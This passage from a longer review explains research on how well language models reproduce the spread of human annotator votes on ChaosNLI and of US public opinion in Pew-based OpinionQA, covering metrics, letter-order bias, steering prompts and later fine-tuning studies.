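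In a second experiment, they gave each model the reasoning written by each of the others, to see whether the final answer depends more on the text or on the model that reads it. On the MNLI questions, the reasoning text accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, so models that read the same reasoning picked nearly the same answers. But the text accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in divergence, while the model reading it accounted for 83.3%. The same pattern held on SNLI and αNLI, where the text accounted for 22.2% and 15.2% of the variation in divergence.

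Chen, Hu and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at ten points. On the MNLI questions, the text accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy after seven-tenths of the reasoning, 65% after nine-tenths and 99.5% at the end. They attribute the late jump to the final sentence, which usually names the chosen answer. The texts rarely discuss how likely the other answers are, so models have little information for dividing the remaining probability among them.

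This is a plausible account of why reasoning determines the top answer, but the evidence about the rest of the distribution is weaker. If the conversion makes every distribution nearly even, a text that strongly favours one answer can't change the divergence much. When the researchers repeated the MNLI analysis with softmax, they got similar results, and the text accounted for 13.3% of the variation. But they first divided the scores by 10, which still leaves the distribution fairly even (40%, 33% and 27% in the example above). The text might well have a larger effect with ordinary softmax.

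### Training a model on the votes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a model to predict the human distribution directly. They used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a fairly small model, and the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI questions. About 2,000 questions were for training and 620 for testing. The model writes out a percentage for each label, and training rewards it according to this formula:

reward = normalized entropy of the human votes × (1 − Jensen-Shannon distance)

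The first factor is meant to give divided questions more weight, and the second rewards a close match. Wu and colleagues compared the model trained this way with the untrained model, a version trained without the entropy factor, and a version rewarded for the percentage it puts on the majority label. They report the distance but not the divergence.

| Version of the model | Distance, SNLI and MNLI together | Distance, MNLI | Distance, SNLI | Accuracy, both together |
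|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.375 | 60% |
| Trained on majority labels | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 70% |
| Trained on the votes, no entropy factor | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.195 | 74% |
| Trained on the votes, with entropy factor | 0.181 | 0.173 | 0.191 | 77% |

Training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved it further from the human distribution, because it learned to put most of its probability on one answer. Training on the annotators' votes improved accuracy and reduced the distance from the human distribution by 52% compared with the untrained model. The headline figure of 62% is relative to the model trained on majority labels.

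The benefit of the entropy factor is doubtful. During training, the model gives four answers to each question, and the method subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. The entropy factor multiplies all four rewards by the same amount, so it scales their average and spread equally and almost cancels out. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the improvement from 0.192 to 0.181 could be due to chance.

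Even the trained model can mispredict how people divide on a question. In an example that Wu and colleagues chose to illustrate its reasoning, 45% of people chose entailment, 17% neutral and 38% contradiction. The untrained model put all its probability on contradiction. The trained model improved on this by spreading its probability more widely, but it put 50% on neutral, the least popular answer.

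### Predicting a hundred votes from four explanations

Collecting a hundred votes is expensive, so some researchers give a model a few people's answers and ask it to estimate the rest. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) added labels and explanations from VariErr to the prompt. They used the 341 MNLI questions with exactly four explanations and tested two open models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B. They computed each model's distribution from the probabilities of the answer letters, averaged over different orders of the options, and used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare it with the human distribution.

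With four labelled explanations, Mixtral's average distance from ChaosNLI's votes fell from 0.292 to 0.208, and Llama 3's fell from 0.245 to 0.232. The uniform baseline on these questions is 0.307. Both models also did better than a direct count of the four annotators' labels, which gives 0.282. Part of that gain may be smoothing. Four people can easily miss an answer that ten in a hundred would choose, and a model that always leaves some probability on every label avoids this error.

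*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the explanations have to come from people. On the same 341 questions and with the same measure, GPT-4o's distance was 0.263 without explanations and 0.207 with the human ones. It was almost as low, at 0.209, when GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the four human labels. With one model-written explanation for each possible label and no human labels, it was 0.242. For Llama 3, this last method was worse than no explanations, at 0.278 compared with 0.262. The human labels therefore seem to matter more than who writes the explanations. But the methods that use human labels need people to answer every new question, unlike a model that predicts the votes from the text alone.

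A model with a smaller distance isn't always better at identifying which questions divide people. Chen, Wang and colleagues show this with distance correlation, which is high when questions with similar human votes also receive similar predictions. The uniform baseline scores zero because it predicts the same distribution for every question. In one comparison, Mixtral had a smaller average distance than Llama 3 (0.211 compared with 0.253) but a lower distance correlation (0.72 compared with 0.81). The researchers then used each model's predictions to train RoBERTa, a smaller model, to label other ChaosNLI questions. RoBERTa's labels scored 0.62 after training on Llama 3's predictions, 0.57 after training on Mixtral's and 0.65 after training on the human votes, where 1 is perfect.

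### Which results can be compared

Papers often use "JSD" for both the Jensen-Shannon distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance. A divergence of 0.09 corresponds to a distance of 0.30, so a reader who takes the divergence for a distance could mistake a result near the uniform baseline for one near human agreement. The table shows each study's best result on MNLI questions, the only kind that all four studies used.

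| Study | MNLI questions tested | Human answers the model received | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Hu and colleagues | All 1,599 | None | Divergence of 0.072, or a distance of at most about 0.27 |
| Wu and colleagues | The MNLI part of a 620-question test set | Votes on about 2,000 other questions | Distance of 0.173 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 341 | Four labels with explanations for each question | Distance of 0.208 |
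| Chen, Peng and colleagues | 341 | Four labels with explanations for each question | Distance of 0.207 |

The two studies with 341 questions are directly comparable. Their results are also roughly comparable with those for the whole MNLI part, because the uniform baseline is almost the same on both sets (0.307 and 0.302). The comparison with Wu and colleagues is less exact. Their table compares the trained model's 0.181, from SNLI and MNLI questions together, with the 0.207 and 0.208 from the 341 MNLI questions. The earlier models that got those two scores were not trained on ChaosNLI's votes. Wu and colleagues also describe the distance as ranging from 0 to 1, which requires base-2 logarithms. If they used them, all their distances are about 20% larger than they would be with natural logarithms, and the trained model did better than its 0.181 indicates.

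Relative to the uniform baseline for each dataset, the trained model did better on SNLI than on MNLI. Its distance was larger on SNLI (0.191, compared with 0.173 on MNLI), but so was the baseline's (0.383, compared with 0.302). It still didn't beat the best earlier SNLI result that Wu and colleagues list, a distance of 0.181 achieved by a 2022 method from Zhou, Nie and Bansal. On MNLI, the model's distance from the hundred annotators is at least twice that of the second human panel, whichever logarithm Wu and colleagues used.

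## OpinionQA: answers of a US survey panel as the reference for model opinions

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Unlike ChaosNLI's files, the dataset includes information about who answered its questions, because the answers come from a survey panel whose members report their age, income, religion, party and other traits.

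### How Pew recruits and weights its panel

The American Trends Panel consists of roughly 10,000 US adults who regularly take Pew's surveys for a small payment. Nobody can volunteer for it. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew recruited the first members through telephone surveys of random landline and mobile numbers in 2014, 2015 and 2017. Since 2018, Pew has sent invitations to random addresses from the US Postal Service's list. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes a survey and can then join. When Pew ran the surveys in OpinionQA, all members answered online, and Pew gave households without internet access a tablet and a data plan.

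Even with random invitations, the people who answer aren't a random sample, because most of those invited drop out at some stage. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* describes the survey of July 2021, the latest in OpinionQA. Of the 11,692 panel members invited, 87% responded, but the response rate falls to 3% when it also counts people who ignored the original recruitment survey or later left the panel.

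Pew uses weights to correct for this. Each member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of selection, so people who were less likely to be invited count for more. Pew then adjusts the weights until the panel matches known characteristics of the US population, and repeats the adjustment for the members who completed a particular survey. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights so that a few people don't influence the results too much.

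Weighting makes the survey's estimates more representative but less precise. The July 2021 survey had 10,221 respondents and a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, about the same as a simple random sample of 4,300 people. A simple random sample of 10,221 people would have a margin of about 1 point.

Pew Research Center screens respondents much less strictly than Nie and colleagues did for ChaosNLI. It looks for people who leave many questions blank or always choose the first or last answer, and in July 2021 it removed only three respondents. Taking surveys regularly could change panel members' views or make them more interested in politics, but Pew reports that most studies, including one of its own, found no serious effect on data quality.

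### Fifteen surveys from 2017 to 2021

Pew Research Center calls each survey a wave. The 15 waves in OpinionQA cover a wide range of subjects, and their dates match those in Pew's *American Trends Panel Datasets*.

| Wave | Dates | Main topic | Questions | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | April 4–18, 2017 | Guns | 78 | 4,168 |
| 27 | May 1–15, 2017 | Automation and driverless vehicles | 96 | 4,135 |
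| 29 | September 14–28, 2017 | Views on gender | 77 | 4,867 |
| 32 | February 26–March 11, 2018 | Community types and sexual harassment | 98 | 6,251 |
| 34 | April 26–May 6, 2018 | Biomedical and food issues | 67 | 2,537 |
| 36 | June 19–July 2, 2018 | Gender and leadership | 139 | 4,587 |
| 41 | December 10–23, 2018 | America in 2050 | 90 | 2,524 |
| 42 | January 7–21, 2019 | Trust in science | 129 | 4,464 |
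| 43 | January 22–February 5, 2019 | Race | 114 | 6,637 |
| 45 | February 19–March 4, 2019 | Misinformation | 95 | 6,127 |
| 49 | June 3–17, 2019 | Privacy and surveillance | 98 | 4,272 |
| 50 | June 25–July 8, 2019 | Relationships and family | 128 | 9,834 |
| 54 | September 16–29, 2019 | Economic inequality | 116 | 6,878 |
| 82 | February 2–7, 2021 | Global attitudes | 104 | 2,596 |
| 92 | July 8–18, 2021 | Political views | 77 | 10,221 |

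Santurkar and colleagues report 1,498 questions, but the counts in their table add up to 1,506. Panel members completed about 80,000 surveys, but the number of people is smaller because many took several. Some of the answers may be out of date. For example, those about driverless vehicles date from May 2017, when hardly anyone had ridden in one.

The 60 demographic groups in OpinionQA come from twelve traits: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, religious attendance, party, income and political ideology. The groups overlap, so one person's answers can count towards the results for women, Southerners and Democrats. OpinionQA doesn't combine traits into groups such as Southern women who are Democrats.

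Pew puts some questions to only part of the sample. In the April 2017 survey, for example, Pew Research Center (2017) asked only the 1,269 gun owners how many of the guns in their home they keep loaded. OpinionQA includes a version of this question. The human answers come only from gun owners, but a model that receives only the question lacks this information. The question is also about the respondent's own life, so a model's answer to it is hardly an opinion. Even for other questions, Santurkar and colleagues use "opinions" as shorthand. They don't think models have opinions of their own, only that models reflect the opinions of the people involved in making them.

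### A question about guns

One question in OpinionQA is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence in the United States. The human shares in the table are from Pew Research Center. The model figures are for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in 2022, and come from an illustration by Santurkar and colleagues in which the prompt describes the respondent as a Democrat.

| Answer | Position on the scale | US public | text-davinci-003, answering as a Democrat |
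|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 1 | 30% | 55% |
| A fair amount | 2 | 29% | 45% |
| Not too much | 3 | 27% | Almost 0% |
| Not at all | 4 | 13% | Almost 0% |
| Refused | None | Under 0.5% | Left out |

The public's combined answers don't show the large difference between the parties. Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017) reports, using Pew's data, that 43% of Democrats chose "a great deal", compared with 15% of Republicans.

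Pew had asked about several possible causes of gun violence in one list. Santurkar and colleagues turned each item into a separate question because they present questions to models one at a time. They also fixed formatting and left out questions whose wording depends on an earlier answer. These small changes remove context. Pew's respondents rated the ease of getting guns both legally and illegally, and 53% said that the ease of getting them illegally contributes a great deal. Someone who sees both items may rate legal access lower than someone who sees it alone.

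### From answers to an alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues compare the weighted human answers with the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters. They leave refusals out of both, because "refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", and rescale the remaining shares to add to 1.

Leaving out refusals has little effect on the human figures, since people refused only about 1.5% of the time. But six of the nine models in the study put 13% to 21% of their probability on refusing, so the comparison leaves out more of their probability. The other three put 2% to 4% on it.

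The next step is to number the answers in order, as in the table. Santurkar and colleagues then calculate the Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the least amount of probability that must move, times how far it moves along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. For numbered answers there is a simple formula. Let P₁ be the share of people who chose the first answer, P₂ the share who chose either of the first two, and so on, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be the same running totals for the model. With N answers:

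WD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₙ₋₁ − Qₙ₋₁|, where n = N

For the gun question, the public's running totals are 0.303, 0.596 and 0.869 after rescaling, and the model's are 0.550, 1 and 1:

WD = 0.247 + 0.404 + 0.131 ≈ 0.78

On average, the model's probability would have to move about three-quarters of a step to match the public. The distance can't be greater than N − 1, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the alignment score for a question:

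alignment = 1 − WD/(N − 1) = 1 − 0.78/3 ≈ 0.74

The score for a set of questions is the average of their individual scores. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose every respondent answers "a great deal", while one model puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and another puts all of its probability on "not at all". The Jensen-Shannon distance is the same for both models, since neither puts any probability on the answer respondents gave. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, so their alignment scores are 0.67 and 0.

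The method treats every step on the scale as equally large, although people may see a bigger difference between "not too much" and "not at all" than between "a great deal" and "a fair amount". Some questions also end with a hedging option such as "neither" or "about the same", which Santurkar and colleagues place at the average of the other positions. For example, the options "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" get positions 1, 2 and 1.5. The greatest possible distance is then 1, while N − 1 is 2. The paper describes the divisor as the maximum distance, so 1 is presumably the intended value.

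This rule doesn't always work well. One question, as the paper lists it, asks whether economic conditions are helping or hurting white people, with the options "helping a lot", "helping a little", "hurting a lot" and "neither". The rule gives "neither" position 2, the same as "helping a little", so a model loses no points for confusing the two.

Alignment scores can look high even for poor predictions. These are the scores that several simple predictions would get against the public's answers to the gun question:

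| Prediction | Alignment |
|---|---|
| One quarter on each answer | 0.91 |
| Certain of "a fair amount" | 0.72 |
| Certain of "a great deal" | 0.59 |
| Certain of "not at all" | 0.41 |

No prediction can score below 0.41 on this question, because the public's answers are spread over the whole scale. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 70% of the answers right. The uniform baseline scores very well here, although it uses no information about guns or the US public. A prediction that puts all its probability on the most popular answer scores worse than one that puts it all on the second most popular, which is nearer the middle of the scale.

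### Representativeness: the nine models of 2023

Santurkar and colleagues measured representativeness as the alignment between people's answers and a model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt describes no group. They calculated it for the whole public and for each of the 60 groups.

The OpinionQA paper tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. Four were base models, which learn only to predict text: ada, davinci, j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The other five were trained further on examples or ratings from people, to bring their answers closer to what users want. Four of these were OpenAI models whose names begin with "text-", and the fifth was AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta.

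None of the models represented the public well. All 60 groups were closer to the overall population than any model was, though this comparison favours the groups a little because their answers are part of the overall result. Most models matched the public about as closely as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. However, the models' scores cover all topics, while the party comparison covers only one, on which the parties disagree strongly.

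OpenAI's tuned models scored lower than its base models. Tuning also changed which groups they matched best, as a comparison of davinci with text-davinci-003 shows:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
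| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 |

The base model was closest to moderates and to people with low incomes and little education, while the tuned model was closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and more education. The base model still matched every group in the table, including liberals, better than the tuned model did. The shift in the closest groups is therefore only a change in their order, though it is often described as a move towards liberal views.

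The workers OpenAI had hired to provide examples and ratings for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues note that these workers resembled the groups that the tuned models matched best. But they don't claim to have found the cause, because OpenAI hadn't published the data or the workers' demographics for the models they tested. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models.

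text-davinci-003 probably scored low in large part because it put more than 99% of its probability on one answer to most questions, whereas people's answers vary. As the gun question shows, even a well-chosen single answer can score as low as 0.72 when the public is divided.

Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation by sharpening each group's distribution until almost all the weight was on its most common answer. For the gun question, this would raise the share of the public choosing "a great deal" from 30% to nearly 100%. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For instance, the model expressed more than 99% approval of President Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues call this almost a caricature, because it leaves out the disagreement among liberals. Comparing only each group's most common answer would have made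 the model appear to represent Democrats very well.

At the other extreme, a model can score well by spreading its probability over the answers. Ada scored highest of the nine models and is also the smallest, with 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) compared with 175 billion for davinci. Its score probably doesn't reflect better knowledge of American opinion, since a weak model whose answers are fairly even would have an advantage by this measure, as the uniform baseline does on the gun question.

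Santurkar and colleagues also identify groups that all the models represented poorly, including people aged 65 or older, widowed people and Mormons. The differences between groups are clearer for the base models. Ada scored 0.800 for the oldest group and 0.828 for people under 30, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.698 and 0.700.

For very small groups, sampling error can also lower the score. A religious group that makes up 1% of the smallest survey has about 25 members. If such a group is evenly divided over four answers, even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would score about 0.93 on average. The effect is smaller for a model whose predictions are far from the true shares.

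Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options to check how much the results depend on the form of the question. The ranking of models and groups stayed largely the same, but some scores changed considerably. Text-davinci-002's score for US citizens fell from 0.762 to 0.709, a larger change than most differences between groups. Later studies have challenged several of the 2023 findings.

### Steerability: answering as a member of a group

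A model with a liberal default might still be able to answer as a conservative when asked. Santurkar and colleagues tested this steerability with 22 groups on 500 questions that often divide them. They used three kinds of prompt:

- In the first, the model sees an earlier survey question about party, religion or another trait, with the group's answer already filled in.
- The second contains a short self-description, such as a statement that the speaker is a Democrat.
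- The third instructs the model to answer as if it belonged to the group.

For each question, they kept the result from whichever prompt came closest to the group's actual answers:

steerability = average over questions of the highest alignment among the three prompts

With steering, every model except ada generally matched the groups better, but only modestly. Most groups improved by similar amounts, so models that matched some groups better than others by default still did so with steering. The differences between groups were smallest for text-davinci-002, which scored 0.824 for liberals and 0.798 for conservatives.

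Even these gains may overstate how well the models could imitate a group. The measure always uses the best score from the three prompts, but someone predicting an unknown answer can't tell which prompt will work best. Even if the prompts only changed the answers at random, the highest of three scores would tend to be higher than a single score.

Much of davinci's improvement with steering might come from additional text making the task clearer, rather than from information about the groups. On the same 500 questions, Santurkar and colleagues added an instruction to read the question carefully and select one option, without mentioning any group. Davinci's alignment with the public rose from 0.793 to 0.844. With steering, its alignment with the various groups ranged from 0.807 to 0.877.

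This explanation doesn't seem to fit text-davinci-003. When the neutral instruction also included an example of the answer format, the model's scores fell slightly for every age group. Its gains from steering therefore more likely come from the group descriptions or from the choice of the best prompt.

### Consistency across topics

A model that matches liberals on average might match conservatives on some subjects. To measure how consistent a model is across subjects, Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics, some of which overlap. For each trait, such as income or ideology, they found the group that the model matched best over all topics. The consistency score is the share of topics on which the model also matched that group best, averaged over the traits.

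The consistency scores ranged from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.62 for ada. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.58. If the best-matching group on each topic were random, the score would be roughly 0.25, so the models showed some consistency. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall and closest to conservatives on religion.

The measure counts only which group comes first, not by how much. When two groups' scores are almost equal, a few questions can change which one comes first, and the model then appears inconsistent. Santurkar and colleagues add that inconsistency isn't always a problem, since people can also hold views that seem inconsistent.

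### A probe, not a benchmark

Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and warn against optimizing its scores indiscriminately. A model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices, and a closer match with a group that holds racist views would not be an improvement. They have similar doubts about steerability, which could make a model more useful to people with different views but could also increase polarization by giving each person answers that confirm what they already think.

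The OpinionQA paper lists several limits of the data. The results apply only to the United States, and other societies may divide along different lines. Survey answers can depend on how specific a question is. People may also give answers they think others will approve of. This social desirability bias has affected the American Trends Panel in the past. A model that matched the recorded answers would then match what people were willing to tell Pew, which may differ from what they believe.

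The multiple-choice format is another limit, because people usually ask language models for text rather than a letter. A model that picks the liberal option in a survey may give a balanced answer on the same subject in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar political leanings in other settings, but they leave open how widely their own results generalize.

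## Later tests of language models on US survey questions

Santurkar and colleagues measured a model's opinions by the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, mostly with the answers in Pew's order. Later studies changed the order of the answers, how the questions were asked and which models were tested, and their findings make some of the 2023 results look different.

### A preference for the letter A

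*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts such as sex, income and health insurance, and the human answers come from about 3.2 million people. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the prompts followed OpinionQA's format.

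People divide almost evenly on the question about their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, so the entropy of human answers differs greatly between the two questions. Each base model's answers had about the same entropy on both questions. Larger base models had higher entropy whatever the question was, so something other than the content of the questions seemed to determine the models' answers.

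Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then showed the models each question with its answers in many orders, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. A model that responds only to the content would choose each letter equally often. All the models had a substantial bias towards A, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning did not weaken this bias.

Averaging a model's answers over all orders of the answer options removes this bias. For example, a model that always gives option A 80% of its probability gives "male" 80% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. After this adjustment, base models of every size gave nearly uniform answers to every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to the uniform baseline than to the population of the country or any state. GPT-4's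 answers were the closest to people's, but they were nearer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The models may still know something about the US population despite these results. A strong preference for one letter pushes the average towards an equal split even if the model has some relevant knowledge. The census questions also ask about the respondent's own life, and there is little reason to expect a model to answer in national proportions when it receives no description of a respondent.

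### Why evenly divided groups look well represented

Nearly uniform answers can make a model appear to represent some groups better than others. Suppose a model puts a quarter of its probability on each of four ordered answers. One group's answers split 30/30/20/20 and another's split 70/20/10/0. OpinionQA's formula gives the model an alignment of 0.93 with the first group and 0.63 with the second, although its answers reflect no information about either group.

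Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, on both the census questions and OpinionQA's surveys, that models generally scored highest for the groups whose answers were spread most evenly across the options. In OpinionQA, these are people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that the 2023 base models matched best. Among the age and marital groups, people aged 65 or older and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers, and all the 2023 models represented them poorly. The researchers conclude that alignment scores are more informative about the groups than about the models or their training data.

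The ranking of groups barely changed when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options. This doesn't rule out the near-uniform explanation, which predicts the same result because shuffling the options for a model doesn't change how evenly people answered. The researchers also used only one random order per question, which leaves the letter bias in the model's answer. The paper reports a small drop in every model's scores after shuffling, but davinci's scores rose by about 0.01 in all four US regions.

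The explanation works less well for text-davinci-003, as the alignment scores for two religious groups show:

| Model | Protestants, Pew's order | Agnostics, Pew's order | Protestants, shuffled | Agnostics, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.799 | 0.780 |
| text-ada-001 (tuned) | 0.707 | 0.696 | 0.653 | 0.647 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.694 | 0.716 | 0.675 | 0.706 |

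Protestants' answers are spread more evenly across the options than agnostics' answers, so a model with nearly uniform answers should match Protestants better. Davinci and text-ada-001 both do. Text-davinci-003 matches agnostics better, and shuffling the order of the options widened the difference from 0.022 to 0.031. A preference for one letter is unlikely to explain this, because in a random order that letter can stand for any answer.

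Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift of OpenAI's tuned models towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also be an artifact of order and letter bias. The figures for text-davinci-003 make this less convincing. Even in their own tests on OpinionQA, three instruction-tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, didn't fit the pattern until the researchers averaged over answer orders. These were the models whose initial training used the most computation.

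### When the letter and the written answer differ

The probability of a letter may also be a poor guide to what a model writes. An instruction-tuned model can begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the researcher then reads the probabilities of letters that the model wasn't about to write. In the 2023 study, the average total probability of the answer letters was as low as about 30% for some models, which is hidden when the letters' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

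Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most likely answer letter differs from the answer it writes. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, presenting the answer options for each question in ten different orders. They also trained a classifier to identify which option the model chose in each written response. The classifier was right on 99% of the responses they had labelled by hand.

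For Llama 2 7B Chat, the letter and the written answer differed in up to 66% of cases, compared with 13% for the 70B version. One reason was that the smaller model declined to answer about half of the questions. OpinionQA's scores leave out refusals, which mattered little for text-davinci-003 but would exclude much of the 7B model's behavior from the comparison.

Adding an example to the prompt made the problem worse for most models. One prompt from the OpinionQA study included a sample question that ended with "Answer: C". With that prompt, C was the most likely letter for Llama 2 70B Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with an instruction to start with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

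For five of the six models, the written answers also changed less when the order of the options changed. Some of this stability may come from refusals, because a model that declines a question in every order counts as consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up with more changes to the prompts, likewise found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose letters and written answers usually agreed. But one written answer per prompt shows only a model's first choice, and researchers still need a distribution of answers to compare a model with a divided public.

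### Describing a distribution and producing one

Meister and colleagues compared three ways to obtain that distribution from a model: reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, having it give a sequence of 30 answers in one reply, and asking it to write out the distribution. They used 100 of OpinionQA's most contentious questions with six groups (Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people), along with an international opinion survey and a new set of ratings of 235 books. The prompt named the group and in some tests included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

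The table gives the average total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of probability on the wrong answers. Lower is better, and the uniform baseline is 0.363.

| Model | Letter probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Verbalized distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | Not reported | 0.325 | 0.226 |
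| Anthropic Haiku | Not reported | 0.309 | 0.254 |

The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. With letter probabilities, all three models that had reported results did worse than the uniform baseline, while every model beat it with a verbalized distribution. A simpler test with a biased coin helps explain why. When the prompt stated how often the coin lands heads, the models could repeat the figure or write a plausible sequence of tosses, but their probabilities for the next toss were far off. Because the prompt gave the figure, lack of knowledge can't explain these errors.

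Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate how each group had answered the OpinionQA and book questions. The average distance between these estimates and the groups' actual answers was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalized distributions. The researchers don't find GPT-4's lower score reassuring, because people are known to misjudge the views of the opposing party, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

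A common alternative is to describe a different person in each query and count the answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 100 OpinionQA questions with five ordered answers. They described 100 people by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and the combined answers had a TVD of 0.46 from Pew's results. When they instead made a single request for the whole public's percentages, without describing anyone, the TVD was 0.22.

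Better descriptions didn't help. The distance was 0.48 even when the descriptions matched real respondents to the question. The problem was that the model's answers varied too little. When Jang and colleagues repeated the same question for the same described person 50 times, the answer was identical every time in 57% of cases. A real person might also be consistent, but people who share all six traits disagree with one another, and the model gives nearly all of them the same opinion.

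Jang and colleagues made use of the sensitivity to answer order by varying the order, the wording of the question and the position of the description from one call to the next. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans also had the same direction as Pew's on 76% of questions, up from 64%, so the extra variation wasn't just noise. The method is still much less accurate than asking for percentages, but it gives each simulated person an answer.

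The lack of variation seems to come largely from training after text prediction. In simpler tests with known target distributions, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models were all further from the target than the base models. For OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 after the final stage.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on 59 economic questions from Pew's September 2019 survey, one of the 15 in OpinionQA. In one test, the models answered in their own words as individual respondents, and another language model assigned each reply to one of Pew's four options. In the other, the models wrote out percentages. The results are averages for the whole public and six groups. The uniform baseline has a TVD of 0.271.

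| Model | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, tuned | Percentages, base | Percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

For individual answers, the base models did clearly better than the tuned ones but only about as well as the uniform baseline. They beat that baseline by a wider margin on Wasserstein distance (0.42 to 0.46, against 0.58 for the baseline), because their errors tended to fall on neighbouring answers. Some of the error may come from the model that sorted the replies, since its agreement with a human expert was only 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

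For percentages, tuning helped two of the three models. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on percentages, did best of all, with a TVD of 0.142. Its average Wasserstein distance corresponds to an alignment of about 0.91 on OpinionQA's scale, compared with 0.81 for the uniform baseline. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2023 because the questions, the groups and the way of asking differ.

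### Training models on survey results

Researchers can also train a model on survey answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew surveys that are not in OpinionQA, with the answers of 22 groups. Each training example contains the name of a group and a question. Training adjusts the model's probabilities for the answer letters so that they have a lower KL divergence from the distribution of the group's real answers.

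They tested four base models on about 500 OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for the 22 groups, with the best result from prompting alone for comparison.

| Prediction | OpinionQA, prompting | OpinionQA, trained | GSS, prompting | GSS, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
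| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| New sample of respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

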